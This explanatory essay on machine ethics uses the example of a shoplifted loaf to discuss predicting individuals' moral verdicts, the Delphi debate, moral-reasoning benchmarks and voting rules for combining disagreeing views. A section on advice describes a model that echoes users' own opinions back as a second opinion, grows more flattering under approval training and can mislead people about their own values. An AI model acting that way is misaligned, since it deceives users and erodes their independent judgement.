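People's inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict their judgements. Even a model that knows Carla's usual verdict will miss the answers in which she departs from it. Two of her own answers to the same question will match even less often, because either could be the unusual one. A model could therefore score above the retest figure of 79.5 per cent in Park and colleagues' study. If every question had two possible answers, a model that knew everyone's usual answer could score as high as 88 per cent.

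*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) examines how inconsistency affects prediction, using 404 people's choices about who should receive a kidney, made over three to five sessions. Prediction errors were 5 to 16 per cent higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules changed a lot than for people who were steady. Some participants seemed to simplify their decisions over time by considering fewer features, while others varied more or less at random. A model should follow the change if Carla becomes more lenient after thinking about hunger, but not if she was just tired that day, and her choices alone may not show which happened.

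Relying on group data can lead to stereotyping. Based on age alone, it may be fair to start by estimating a 35 per cent chance that a 70-year-old will judge the theft acceptable. But a model that answers "unacceptable" for everyone over 65 misrepresents about a third of them. Language models can also exaggerate differences between groups. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) reports that assigning models a persona changed their choices more than demographic differences change people's. GPT-4o reversed its usual preference about social status when it answered as a progressive.

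A person's own answers can keep a model's simulation of them from relying too heavily on demographics. Park and colleagues tested whether their simulations agreed more with the real person or with a prediction based only on age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations based on a short self-description agreed more with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 percentage points. Those based on interviews and surveys agreed more with the person, by 3.6 points.

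Even an accurate prediction of what someone will say may not predict what they will do. Park and colleagues' participants also played five games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to share with another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, slightly worse than predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21, so their behaviour was more predictable than the model's results suggest.

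Carla might say in a survey that she blames the man, yet let him go if she caught him in her own shop. Afterwards she might think that she had been too soft, or that seeing him had shown her what was wrong with her earlier view, so her conduct would not necessarily reveal her real judgement. A developer has to decide whether the model should predict her survey answer, her conduct or her later judgement.

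### Advice, incapacity and echoes

A model that can predict someone's verdicts could give them advice based on their own values. Suppose Anna works in a small shop and catches a hungry man stealing a loaf. If the model has learned that she puts need before ownership but worries about small shops, its advice could begin with who will bear the loss rather than with a general lecture on theft. The model could also show her where her answers seem to conflict. If she accepted a poor parent's theft of baby products but condemned a starving man's theft of bread, it could prompt her to explain the difference. A failed prediction can also be useful, because it may identify a question she has not thought through.

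Prediction is needed more when the person cannot answer. If an unconscious patient has left no instructions, relatives and doctors may have to judge what treatment the patient would have wanted. A model with a record of the patient's views on risk, dependence and religion could give them more evidence. Grief or a wish to keep the patient alive might also affect the model's prediction less than a relative's judgement.

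But a mistake here would be serious and hard to detect. If a patient never recovers, nobody can compare the prediction with what the patient goes on to say, as the studies of digital twins did. An unconscious patient also cannot delete a wrong conclusion about their values, as participants in the experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues could. When little is recorded about the patient, the prediction will depend mostly on their group, so doctors might withhold a treatment because people of the same age or religion usually decline it. Even if the probabilities are well calibrated, a judgement predicted at 83 per cent will be wrong about one time in six. Relatives should therefore see the probability and the answers it is based on, not only the verdict.

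When the person can answer, the risk is that the model will simply echo their views. If Carla asks whether the man's act was acceptable and the model gives its prediction of her verdict, she hears her own opinion presented as a second opinion. Anna, asking the same question, would hear the opposite. Both might be pleased, and further training on users' approval would make the model echo them more.

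People's approval is also weak evidence that a model has described them correctly. Wojtowicz and colleagues ran a second experiment, on choosing films. Participants who could keep or remove the model's conclusions preferred the resulting summaries of their tastes, even though their corrections did not make the model's predictions more accurate.

A model's description of someone can also change how they see themselves. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants compared two charts of their values, one based on a standard questionnaire and one that a language model had inferred from their conversations. Three quarters thought the questionnaire chart represented them better. The model treated one participant's silence on a subject as a sign that he did not value it, and its fluent explanation led him towards doubting his own position. If Carla reads that she cares little about hungry people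 and comes to believe it, her later answers may seem to confirm the mistake.

The data needed to predict Carla's verdict could also help someone change it. Jiang and colleagues warn that models fitted to individual values could expose private information, weaken independent thinking and help people manipulate others' political views. For example, a retailer that wanted support for harsher penalties could show Carla stories about thieves who had walked past an open charity, and Anna stories about small shops that had closed.

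A developer can reduce the risk of echoing by keeping the prediction separate from the advice. The model could tell Carla that, judging by her earlier answers, she would probably blame the man because he could have gone to a charity. It could then tell her that the local food bank had closed a month earlier and explain why Anna thinks nobody should have to beg for food.

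## Should the model learn what people think or what is right?

A model might predict both Carla's and Britain's verdicts on the loaf perfectly without giving anyone a reason to think either is correct. A developer still has to decide whether the model should aim at correctness, and there is a serious case for each of the three targets.

### The case for each target

The main advantage of training a model to report what people think is that developers can check its answers. If a model's answer is that 47 per cent of Britons accept theft by a starving person, a new poll can show that the answer is wrong. Jiang and colleagues give two further reasons for training Delphi on people's verdicts instead of on rules. Conflicting abstract principles are hard for models to apply, and whoever writes the rules has to decide which principles to consider. Training on many people's judgements of familiar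 cases reduces the influence of the researchers' own moral views, though Jiang and colleagues accept that it cannot remove that influence entirely.

In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) makes a similar case about testing models, arguing that tests of what a model ought to say risk treating one culture's outlook as the standard for everyone. Johnson's alternative compares a model's probability for each answer to a World Values Survey question with the share of people in each country who gave that answer. On whether people would object to having homosexual neighbours, a Google model from 2022 came closest to Russia and Vietnam and was furthest from the Netherlands. The comparison does not rank these countries' views, but a developer deciding whether to release the model would probably want to know whether the attitude is acceptable as well as where it is common.

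The simplest argument for a normative target is that people who bring a moral question to a model usually want to know about the act. If Anna has caught a man with a loaf under his coat and asks whether it would be wrong to let him go, telling her what percentage of people think so does not answer her question. A normative target also allows a model to judge something wrong when most people accept it. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe. Suppose annotators there judged a hungry Roma man more harshly than anyone else who took the same loaf in the same circumstances. A model with a descriptive target should reproduce that difference, which a model with a normative target should reject.

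The drawback of teaching a model what is right is that someone has to decide what that is. A developer who builds a mistaken theory of property into a popular chatbot may mislead millions of people, far more than a philosopher with the same theory would, and no survey would reveal the mistake.

An idealised target seems to offer the advantages of both. It starts from people's own values, so the developer does not have to choose a doctrine, and it corrects for ignorance and inconsistency, so it can reject a popular verdict. Jiang and colleagues trace their approach to a 1951 proposal by Rawls to collect people's judgements on many cases and look for the principles behind them. Rawls later thought that principles of justice should also correct the judgements. In this method, called *reflective equilibrium*, a person revises principles that lead to verdicts they cannot accept, and verdicts that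 conflict with principles they cannot give up.

Carla might start from the principle that nobody may take another person's property without asking. She then imagines a child having a severe allergic reaction beside an unattended bag that contains an adrenaline injector. She thinks a passer-by may use the injector, so she changes her principle to require asking only when there is time and someone to ask. She still condemns the man with the loaf, because the shopkeeper was standing at the till. If she learns that the shopkeeper had already refused him, her principle does not cover what he may do next, and she has to think again.

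Nobody can observe where this process would end, so a developer could defend almost any answer by claiming that Carla would agree if she thought about it longer. Her actual disagreement would not refute the claim, because the claim is about what she would think if she were better informed. Her conclusion might also depend on which cases she considered first.

### The dispute over Delphi

Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive because it learned from records of what people think. Talat and colleagues, developing the argument of *A Word on Machine Ethics*, reply that this does not make its answers descriptive, because a moral judgement concerns how things ought to be and Delphi exists to produce moral judgements. They argue that if the aim had been to describe public opinion, the developers should have shown how Delphi compares with surveys, fieldwork and behavioural experiments. They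 also point out that the developers called the training data a "moral textbook" for machines, which a description of people's opinions would not need.

They also object that users can do little about a verdict they reject. Moral views change through argument. If Ben tells Carla that she is too harsh, she can ask for his reasons and hold him to them. Delphi gives no reasons to dispute, and nobody takes responsibility for its answer, because the annotators never judged the new case and the developers do not endorse the result. Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy" because the system relies on the views of a majority that never had a chance to debate. EU data protection law lets people challenge some automated decisions, but a shop's customers would find it hard to challenge a moral verdict hidden inside the software that decides whether to call the police.

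Talat and colleagues would prefer developers not to automate moral judgement. They point out that a seat belt prevents injuries without understanding ethics, and that developers can add similar safeguards to other machines. This works for a system with a narrow job, but people will ask a general chatbot about stealing bread whether or not its makers intended it to answer.

Delphi's developers responded to an earlier draft of this critique when they revised their paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021). They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has published people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them, and say readers can interpret Delphi's answers the same way. They write that claiming everyone ought to accept the most common opinion "requires additional arguments", which they do not offer. They oppose using Delphi for real decisions,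 but concede that people may treat it as a moral authority anyway.

Two possible answers about the food case help to show where each side is right:

- "Most Britons with a view accept this."
- "This is acceptable."

The first claim is about Britons, and Carla can believe it while thinking that the man did wrong. Polling can show that it is false, and YouGov's latest poll barely supports it, because the majority among respondents who expressed a view is smaller than the margin of error. The claim could also be true this year and false next year.

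The second answer is a claim about the theft. Carla cannot accept it without changing her mind. Unless "acceptable" just means "accepted by most Britons", no poll can refute the claim, and anyone who makes it should be able to give reasons.

The comparison with the World Values Survey supports answers that report what people think. The survey's figures come with a country, a period and a question, but Delphi's "it's bad" comes with none of these. Users could mentally add "according to our annotators", but many will not. Talat and colleagues are therefore right about the answers Delphi gave, although a system could report moral opinions without endorsing them, as Delphi's developers argue.

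Talat and colleagues also object that a system like Delphi reinforces existing norms. This objection is about the system's effects, and it applies to the first answer too. Jiang and colleagues themselves note that people are more likely to say others should avoid an act if they believe most people do avoid it. Likewise, an undecided user who reads that most Britons accept the theft may start to accept it. But newspaper reports of YouGov polls can have the same effect, and they are still descriptions of opinion, so influence alone does not make a statement normative.

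### Why "ought" does not follow from "is"

In the eighteenth century, David Hume observed that writers on morality often move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be the case without explaining the step. Setting out the argument from the British poll in full shows what is missing:

1. Most Britons with a view accept theft by a starving person.
2. Whatever most Britons with a view accept is acceptable.
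3. Therefore, theft by a starving person is acceptable.

The conclusion depends on the second premise, which is a moral claim. Better polling can strengthen the first premise but not the second. The second is also hard to believe, because it implies that slavery would be acceptable in a society where most people approved of it, and that the first opponents of slavery there would be mistaken until they had persuaded a majority.

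A more cautious premise is that people's verdicts are evidence of what is right. Jiang and colleagues describe how a moral realist might defend this. When many people guess how many marbles are in a jar, most guesses are poor but the average can be close, and averaging moral judgements might similarly approach the moral truth. Talat and colleagues reject this reasoning using a similar example, a contest to guess the weight of an ox in which the average guess was very near the true weight. They call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because a moral question, unlike the ox's weight, has no single answer that anyone can verify.

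Realists would deny that last claim, but averaging has a problem even if they are right. It cancels out errors that vary from person to person, but not errors that people share. Suppose each of *n* people is wrong by a shared amount *b* plus an individual error, and the individual errors are independent, average zero and have variance σ². The expected squared error of the average guess is:

b² + σ²/*n*

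If the individual errors have a standard deviation of 50 kilograms and there is no shared error, the average of 100 guesses will typically be about 5 kilograms out. But if a thick winter coat makes everyone guess 30 kilograms too high, the average will be about 30 kilograms out no matter how many people guess.

A prejudice that most of a society holds pushes people's judgements in the same direction, as the ox's winter coat would push guesses of its weight. A shared perspective could distort a poll about hunger even without hostility, since nearly everyone who answers has probably eaten that day. Weighing the ox would expose the shared error, but no comparable test exists for a verdict on the theft. A majority's opinion is therefore better evidence when people's mistakes are likely to be independent than when they share an interest or a prejudice.

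The two sides also disagree about whether contradictory judgements can produce a coherent standard. Talat and colleagues argue that diverse verdicts are useful for describing opinion, but that a moral standard built from them would contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues call this a philosophical mistake, because scientists start with conflicting measurements and correct them, and reflective equilibrium is meant to do the same for moral judgements. This is a good answer to the claim that the inputs must agree, and it supports using people's verdicts as a starting point. But Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi, the model they developed, does not resolve conflicts as reflective equilibrium requires, so their argument does not support treating its output as a coherent standard.

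### Moral choices in a descriptive system

The developer of a model that only reported opinions would still have to make moral choices, such as whose opinions to report. Reporting what "most Britons with a view" think excludes people who are unsure, and gives someone who has never missed a meal the same weight as someone who often misses meals. The developer could instead report the views of shopkeepers, or of people who have gone hungry. Knowing what each group thinks is not enough to decide whose opinions matter.

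Developers also choose which question to ask. Talat and colleagues point out that "should I do my homework?" can be about a person's wishes, goals or obligations, and that only the last is a moral question. Someone might similarly agree that the man "should" have taken the loaf, meaning only that it was his best chance of a meal. Jiang and colleagues deliberately included judgements about manners in Delphi's data, citing psychologists who find no coherent boundary between moral rules and social conventions. A developer who thinks there is a boundary would collect different data and might get stricter or more lenient verdicts.

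Developers also decide which opinions to correct. When Jiang and colleagues retrained Delphi to reduce its biases, they again collected judgements from ordinary people, but deliberately chose many questions about race, gender or other social identities. They measured the improvement against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and acknowledged that this standard excludes the opinions of anyone who supports slavery.

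Most people would approve of that exclusion, but the reason for it is moral. Correcting nothing would also be a moral choice, because it would pass on any prejudices the annotators had. The claim that a descriptive target imposes no doctrine is therefore only partly true. If annotators judge a hungry man more harshly because he is Roma, a developer who corrects their verdict relies on the principle that ethnicity is irrelevant to guilt. That principle is far less controversial than a complete theory of property, and the developer can state it so that users know what has changed.

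### What tests of moral reasoning measure

Several papers from 2026 ask whether researchers are testing the right thing. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most evaluations neglect normative ethics, the study of which moral principles are correct and how they apply. They distinguish two tasks:

- **The moral value problem:** given a question *q* and a population π, predict P(*j* | *q*, π), the share of the population that would give each judgement *j*.
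- **The moral norm problem:** given a question *q* and a moral theory *T*, produce a judgement *j* and a justification *r* that validly derives *j* from the theory's principles and the relevant facts.

A model can be good at predicting what people think or at reasoning about what is right without being good at both. It could predict the British split exactly without producing a valid argument. Another could reason correctly from Pufendorf's theory to the conclusion that the man should first have offered to work for the loaf, which would contradict many Britons.

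Kierans and colleagues argue that researchers often test whether a model has learned what people think, then describe the result as evidence about whether it has learned what is right. They particularly criticise the use of questionnaires that measure how much importance a model gives to values such as avoiding harm. Giving importance to avoiding harm does not settle how to act. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected, a Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means regardless of the total harm, and a virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate person would do.

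Even a perfect solution to the moral norm problem would not teach a model what is right, because the problem takes the moral theory as given. A model could correctly derive from Aquinas that a starving man may take bread, and from a strict theory of property rights that he may not. These two valid arguments would not answer Anna's question. The paper proposes datasets in which experts would set out what each theory implies. These could help models explain the options, but choosing between theories requires further argument about which premises to accept.

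*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests models' reasoning without requiring a particular verdict. The researchers recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, more than half of them from the United States, to write 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion names one thing that a good response should do or avoid, such as identifying a relevant consideration, and has a weight from −3 to 3. To check for bias, the researchers asked experts to write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments had almost the same average score, 0.53 and 0.55.

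Another 150 examples test whether models can reason according to five ethical theories. The table reduces each theory to a simplified question and gives an example of how that question might apply to the loaf.

| Theory | Question about an act | In the food case |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | Could everyone act on the same principle, and does the act respect other people? | Could there still be property if everyone in need took food? |
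| Bentham's act utilitarianism | Does it lead to the best balance of pleasure over pain? | Does the man's relief outweigh the shop's loss and any later effects? |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | What would a person of good character do? | Would a just and generous person take the loaf, or refuse to give it? |
| Scanlon's contractualism | Could anyone reasonably reject a principle that allows it? | Who has the stronger objection, the hungry man or the shopkeeper? |
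| Gauthier's contractarianism | Would self-interested people agree to rules that allow it? | What would people with plenty of food gain by agreeing? |

Chiu and colleagues found that models favoured some moral theories, including Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, possibly as a side effect of how developers train them. They tested models from 2025, so current ones may be more even-handed. If they aren't, a user who asks for the best arguments about stealing a loaf of bread may get a good utilitarian case and a poor Aristotelian one, and conclude that Aristotle has little to offer.

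The benchmark itself contains normative choices. One of its five categories of criteria requires that a response not give illegal or harmful advice. A response that advised a starving person to take bread could therefore lose marks under English law, however well it argued that the law is wrong. There is also a problem with interpreting the scores. Kierans and colleagues argue that because *MoReBench* mixes criteria about theories with criteria about outcomes, readers cannot tell from a low score whether a model misunderstood a theory or misapplied it. They also warn that the length-adjusted score can reward short responses that reveal little reasoning.

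Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, question whether moral tests should have correct answers. They reviewed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared models' verdicts with a "ground truth", a set of answers that researchers treat as correct. Some papers took these answers from paid workers and others from experts. Snoswell and colleagues argue that, except in extreme cases, evaluators cannot obtain a moral ground truth, because reasonable people disagree and different ways of combining their judgements give different results. Their argument is compatible with moral realism, since there could be a right answer about the loaf that no evaluator can certify.

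They propose that a model should instead be reasonable, which is the standard people expect of one another. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes. Anna and Carla could both meet this standard, but a model that condemned the hungry man while approving of stealing jewellery for fun would not.

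This suits hard cases, and the developer no longer has to choose between Anna and Carla. But the developer still has to decide which views are too unreasonable for a model to express, such as whether it is reasonable to condemn a man who would have died that night without the loaf. Kant's general principle that necessity never makes a wrong lawful might seem to support condemning him, while Aquinas would say that he took what was already his.

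Snoswell and colleagues also found that only three of the 69 papers tested whether a model recognises when it needs more information, and that none checked whether the reasons a model gives actually led to its verdict. Both tests matter for the food case. A good adviser would ask whether the food bank was open before judging the man. And if a model's stated reason for condemning him is that he had alternatives, its verdict should change when he has none.

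*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes the objection to ground truth further. Some researchers score models on how they identify and weigh the relevant features of a case, using ethicists' reasoning as the standard. The paper argues that this still assumes a human standard of correctness, which will not suit every group whose values a model might serve. It proposes testing whether a model meets certain structural conditions for moral competence before anyone chooses the values it should follow. Such a test could rule out an incoherent model, but it could not decide between opposing views that are each coherent.

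### Does one standard apply to people, machines and designers?

The three targets don't specify whose conduct the model should learn to judge. An act that is right for a person may be wrong for a machine to do, or for an engineer to program a machine to do. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,002 US adults that tested whether people make these distinctions.

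All participants read about a runaway mine train that would crash and kill the four miners on board unless someone diverted it onto a side rail, where it would kill one. The researchers randomly varied whose decision participants judged, then asked whether diverting the train was permissible and whether the person or robot should do it. The fourth group judged the engineers' decision to program the robot to divert the train.

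| Whose decision participants judged | Permissible (%) | Should do it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1 | 73.1 |
| A robot | 71.1 | 78.7 |
| A robot "programmed by the company's engineers" | 61.8 | 68.3 |
| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9 | 65.3 |

People judged the repairman and the robot similarly, and the 5.6-point gap on the second question could be due to chance. Support for diverting the train was 8 to 13 points lower when the story mentioned the robot's engineers than when it did not. Compared with the repairman, support in the version with engineers was only 5 to 9 points lower, and the differences on the second question were not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people become stricter about a machine when reminded that somebody designed it, but weaker evidence that they hold designers to a stricter standard than other people.

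Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. Programming the robot turns a tragic exception into a rule for every future case, which may seem worse than making one decision in an emergency. Alternatively, people may object to letting a machine make a life-or-death decision. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The first would also apply to theft. A security guard who lets one hungry man leave with a loaf makes a single exception. An engineer who programs a supermarket's cameras to ignore anyone who looks hungry creates a policy, which thieves will soon learn to exploit by pretending to be hungry. Someone could approve of the guard and reject the program, much as Lord Denning feared that a general defence of necessity, once allowed, could not be limited. If so, a model trained on people's verdicts about the guard would mispredict their verdicts about the cameras. Nobody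 has yet tested this for theft, and responses to a dilemma about killing, put only to Americans, are a weak guide.

The wording also mattered, as about 13 per cent of participants answered the two questions differently. Eighty-nine people thought that diverting the train was impermissible but should happen, and 43 thought that it was permissible but should not happen. For these people, a developer who asked only one of the questions would have recorded the opposite verdict to a developer who asked only the other.

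Finding out which standards people apply does not establish which ones they should apply. Designers may really have stricter duties because they have time to think and their decisions affect more people, or participants may just have been uneasy about robots. Chen and Xie therefore treat the choice between the three standards as a normative question.

### Does following each user's own ethics avoid the problem?

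A developer might hope to avoid choosing a morality for everyone by having the model predict and follow each user's own. This works well for some decisions. If Carla asks how much of her salary to give to a food bank, her own values are a sensible place to start, and a model that predicts them accurately could help her act on them more consistently.

But when Carla asks whether the man did wrong, she may already know what she would say and want to know whether she is right. Predicting her answer does not help her find out, however accurate the prediction is, because a perfect model of Carla would reproduce her mistakes. Predicting what she would think if she were better informed could correct her mistakes about the facts, but not any mistake in her values.

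Suppose Anna works at the shopkeeper's till, and her model correctly predicts that she would approve of letting the man keep the loaf. Her values are a good guide to whether she should buy it for him with her own money, but they do not show that she may give away the shopkeeper's bread. If the shopkeeper's model correctly predicts that he would want it back, both predictions are accurate, and Anna still does not know whether to stop the man at the door.

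The man could also consult a model, which might correctly predict that he thinks he owes the shop nothing. If Grotius is right, the man must still pay for the loaf when he can.

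## Acting for many people who disagree

Suppose Anna and Carla work different shifts in a supermarket that uses a model to handle theft reports. Staff describe what happened, and the model closes the report, asks the person to pay later or calls the police. If the model follows the views of whoever files the report, the hungry man's treatment will depend on the staff rota. The model will close the report if he takes a loaf during Anna's shift and call the police if he does the same during Carla's. A public chatbot has a milder version of this problem whenever it needs one default answer for everybody.

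The man does not use the model, so if it follows each user, he has no say in a decision that affects him more than anyone. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same point about driverless cars. A car that learns from its occupants may drive fast because that suits them, even though driving slower would pollute less and be better for almost everyone else. Programming alone can change a car's energy efficiency by 13 per cent.

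The supermarket's owner could set one policy for all staff, which would make the decisions consistent. The owner has the authority to forgive the loss of a loaf, but it is less clear that the owner alone should decide whether a hungry man faces arrest. The owner may also find it hard to tell whether the model is applying the policy for the right reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of how well models follow an organisation's own values, found that in one field, models made about equally accurate final decisions even though they differed greatly in how closely their decision process matched those values.

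### Three responses to moral disagreement

In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) compares moral disagreement with two kinds of disagreement that are easier to handle. If the staff disagree about whether the food bank is open, the model can treat each person's belief as evidence of the fact. If they disagree about what music to play in the shop, no fact would settle the matter, so they need a fair compromise. When they disagree about whether to call the police on a hungry man, it is not obvious whether to look for the truth or for a compromise. The model could also apply a moral theory and largely ignore who believes what.

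The simplest approach is for the designer to apply the moral theory they believe is true. If they are right, the model will act rightly, but the theory may be what people disagree about. The designer could instead look for principles that everyone already accepts, such as human rights, or would accept under fair conditions. Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing their position in society. People who did not know whether they would be the shopkeeper or the hungry man might permit theft in extreme need, or might forbid it for fear of disorder. Robinson observes that we can disagree about what such people would choose and about how much their choice should matter. She therefore treats the search for agreement as a first step, which may narrow a disagreement but often leaves some unresolved.

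A compromise uses people's actual views to reach a decision they can see as fair, for example by a vote. In the supermarket, the model might ask the man to pay later, which Anna would find a little harsh and Carla a little soft.

The remaining approach treats people's opinions as evidence of the moral truth. The model gives each view a probability and chooses the action with the best expected moral result. Suppose it estimates a 40 per cent chance that the man did nothing wrong. Suppose also that calling the police on an innocent man would be a moral loss of 10, and letting a wrongdoer go would be a loss of 3. The expected losses are:

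- calling the police: 0.4 × 10 = 4
- closing the report: 0.6 × 3 = 1.8

The model should therefore close the report, even though it estimates that the man probably did wrong. But this decision depends on the invented losses as much as on the probability. If Carla thinks leniency encourages theft and would swap the two losses, the model should call the police.

Robinson considers applying a theory the weakest response, but finds that neither of the other two is better in general. She proposes choosing the design with the least *moral risk*, which depends on both the chance of acting wrongly and how much would be lost. Which design that is depends on the details, especially the quality of the information. For example, a vote based on people's Amazon purchases might be riskier than using moral philosophers' views as evidence, but better data about the voters could reverse that.

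In the supermarket, this favours actions that nearly every moral view permits. Owners may forgive a debt, so writing off one loaf wrongs hardly anyone, while an arrest could do the man serious and lasting harm. A policy of writing off every loaf is harder to assess, because Carla would count the extra thefts as a moral loss too. Under the proposal, a designer should compare the risks, but people who disagree about the theft may also disagree about how large each risk is.

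### Letting models of people vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a version of the compromise approach using data from the Moral Machine, the website about driverless cars. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask people to choose between pairs of outcomes.
2. Use each person's choices to learn a model of that person's preferences.
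3. Combine the individual models into one summary model.
4. When a new dilemma arises, use the summary model to estimate how the voters would rank the options, and apply a voting rule.

The system draws on 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. It is meant only for cases where the law gives no answer and no technical means can prevent a crash.

A car about to crash has only a split second to decide, which is too little time to count 1.3 million votes. In the third step, the researchers therefore average the weights that people give to features such as age and the number of victims, and the car chooses the option that scores highest on the average weights. To test this shortcut, the researchers compared its choices with the results of simulated votes among the individual models. The two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten.

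Averaging and voting can give different results when some people feel more strongly than others. Suppose Anna's and Ben's models each score closing the report 1 point above calling the police, while Carla's scores it 4 points below. Closing the report wins a vote by two to one, but the average difference is (1 + 1 − 4) / 3, or about −0.67, so averaging favours calling the police. Such conflicts were evidently rare in the Moral Machine data, but they could be more common in judgements about theft.

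*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) responds to fairness concerns about averaging by consulting each model separately and then applying a voting rule. Over a series of decisions, a proportional rule lets each group of voters get its way roughly as often as its size warrants. For theft reports, this could mean judging some hungry people by Anna's standard and others by Carla's. That may be fair to the voters, but it is hard to defend to a man who happened to be judged by Carla's standard.

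Noothigattu and some of his colleagues also worked on a system for allocating donated food with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and employees. Many compared up to 100 pairs of options, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. These voters knew far more about the decisions than most visitors to the Moral Machine, but the people who would eat the food were represented only by the organisations that served them.

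### Three choices before anyone votes

Seth Baum argues that society has no single collective moral view waiting to be discovered. Designers have to make three choices first, and each can change the result:

- **Standing:** whose views count
- **Measurement:** how to find out what those views are
- **Aggregation:** how to combine them

The supermarket could give standing to its customers, to everyone in the town or to people who have gone hungry. Excluding shoplifters would assume that hungry people who take food are wrongdoers, which is the point in dispute, though it might seem reasonable because some democracies bar convicted criminals from voting. Excluding children would leave out some of the people for whom parents steal. Baum also cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of standing granted carelessly. Microsoft designed Tay to learn from the Twitter users who talked to it, and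 they soon taught it to be obscene.

Measurement can matter just as much, as YouGov's widely differing results for the starving shoplifter show. The supermarket would also need to ask about the decision its model will make, because asking whether the theft was acceptable would not reveal that Ben opposes calling the police.

Designers cannot leave these choices to the model. A vote on who should have a vote needs an initial set of voters, which is why women in the United States first gained the vote through the votes of men. Baum also finds a tension between two common reasons for following society's views. One is that people deserve a say in decisions that affect them, and the other is that crowds reach better answers than individuals. Calling an answer better requires a standard other than the crowd's opinion, but the first reason was meant to avoid imposing such a standard.

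A system that follows public opinion also gives people a reason to manipulate that opinion, as Baum argues in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. A retail chain could change the model's decisions by running advertisements about violent shoplifters shortly before the survey.

### One poll, three possible winners

Even when everyone agrees on the voters and the survey, the choice of voting rule can decide the verdict. In the latest British poll, YouGov found that 47 per cent of people accepted a starving person's theft of food, 45 per cent did not, and 36 per cent accepted theft by someone who merely could not afford food. If everyone in the last group also accepts the starving case, and we leave out the 8 per cent with no clear view of that case, about 49 per cent of the rest accept neither theft, 12 per cent accept only the starving person's, and 39 per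 cent accept both.

YouGov did not ask people to rank these positions, but we can assume that those at either end prefer the middle position to the opposite extreme.

| Share of voters (%) | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | Never | Only if starving | Also if unaffordable |
| 12 | Only if starving | Either of the others | Either of the others |
| 39 | Also if unaffordable | Only if starving | Never |

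Four common voting rules give different results:

- **Most first choices (plurality):** "never" wins with 49 per cent.
- **Head-to-head contests:** "only if starving" wins, because it beats "never" by 51 to 49 and "also if unaffordable" by 61 to 39.
- **Points (the Borda count):** if each first choice earns two points and each second choice one, "only if starving" wins with 112 points per 100 voters. "Never" gets at most 110.
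- **A run-off between the top two:** "only if starving" drops out, and its supporters decide the result. "Never" wins unless nearly all of them prefer "also if unaffordable", which would then win by 51 to 49.

Any of the three positions could therefore win without anyone changing their mind. If "never" wins, the man who took the loaf did wrong. If "also if unaffordable" wins, the theft was acceptable because he had no money. If "only if starving" wins, the model still has to decide whether two days without food counts as starving.

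The poll also can't establish a margin as small as 51 to 49. If "never" really had 51 per cent support, it would win the head-to-head contests as well, but the points system could still choose "only if starving", because nearly everyone else ranks it second.

Common voting rules disagree in this example, even though Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the rules all agree in their system. Their proof applies to the summary model, which treats differences between voters as random variation around one set of average preferences. Under that assumption, the option with the highest average value wins whichever of these rules is used. The British figures do not fit this pattern, because "only if starving" beats both rivals head to head but is the first choice of only 12 per cent. Averaging people's models before the vote makes the rules agree by removing the division between the groups.

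Designers could ask for ratings instead of rankings, but they would still need a rule for combining them. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a family of such rules. If *u* stands for each person's rating, the group's score for an option is:

score = (average of *u*^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

When α is 0, this is the ordinary average. As α rises, low ratings count for more, until only the lowest matters. (When α is exactly 1, the rule uses the geometric mean.) The table applies the two extremes to invented ratings out of 10.

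| Action | Anna | Ben | Carla | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the report | 10 | 7 | 1 | 6.0 | 1 |
| Ask him to pay later | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5.7 | 4 |
| Call the police | 0 | 2 | 9 | 3.7 | 0 |

Choosing the option with the highest average rating means closing the report, while choosing the one with the highest minimum rating means asking the man to pay later, because nobody finds that intolerable. Both rules assume that a 10 from Anna means the same as a 10 from Carla, which may not be true. The table has no column for the man's own ratings, and adding one could change the result again.

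### Does voting only move the moral choice?

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that combining people's opinions "merely relocates" difficult moral choices. They distinguish weighing the moral considerations in a case, such as hunger and ownership, from combining different people's judgements about it. Deciding who counts, what to ask them and how to combine their answers also takes moral judgement, so developers who hope the second task can replace the first still face moral choices. Once a model is trained, the people affected by those choices may be unable to see them.

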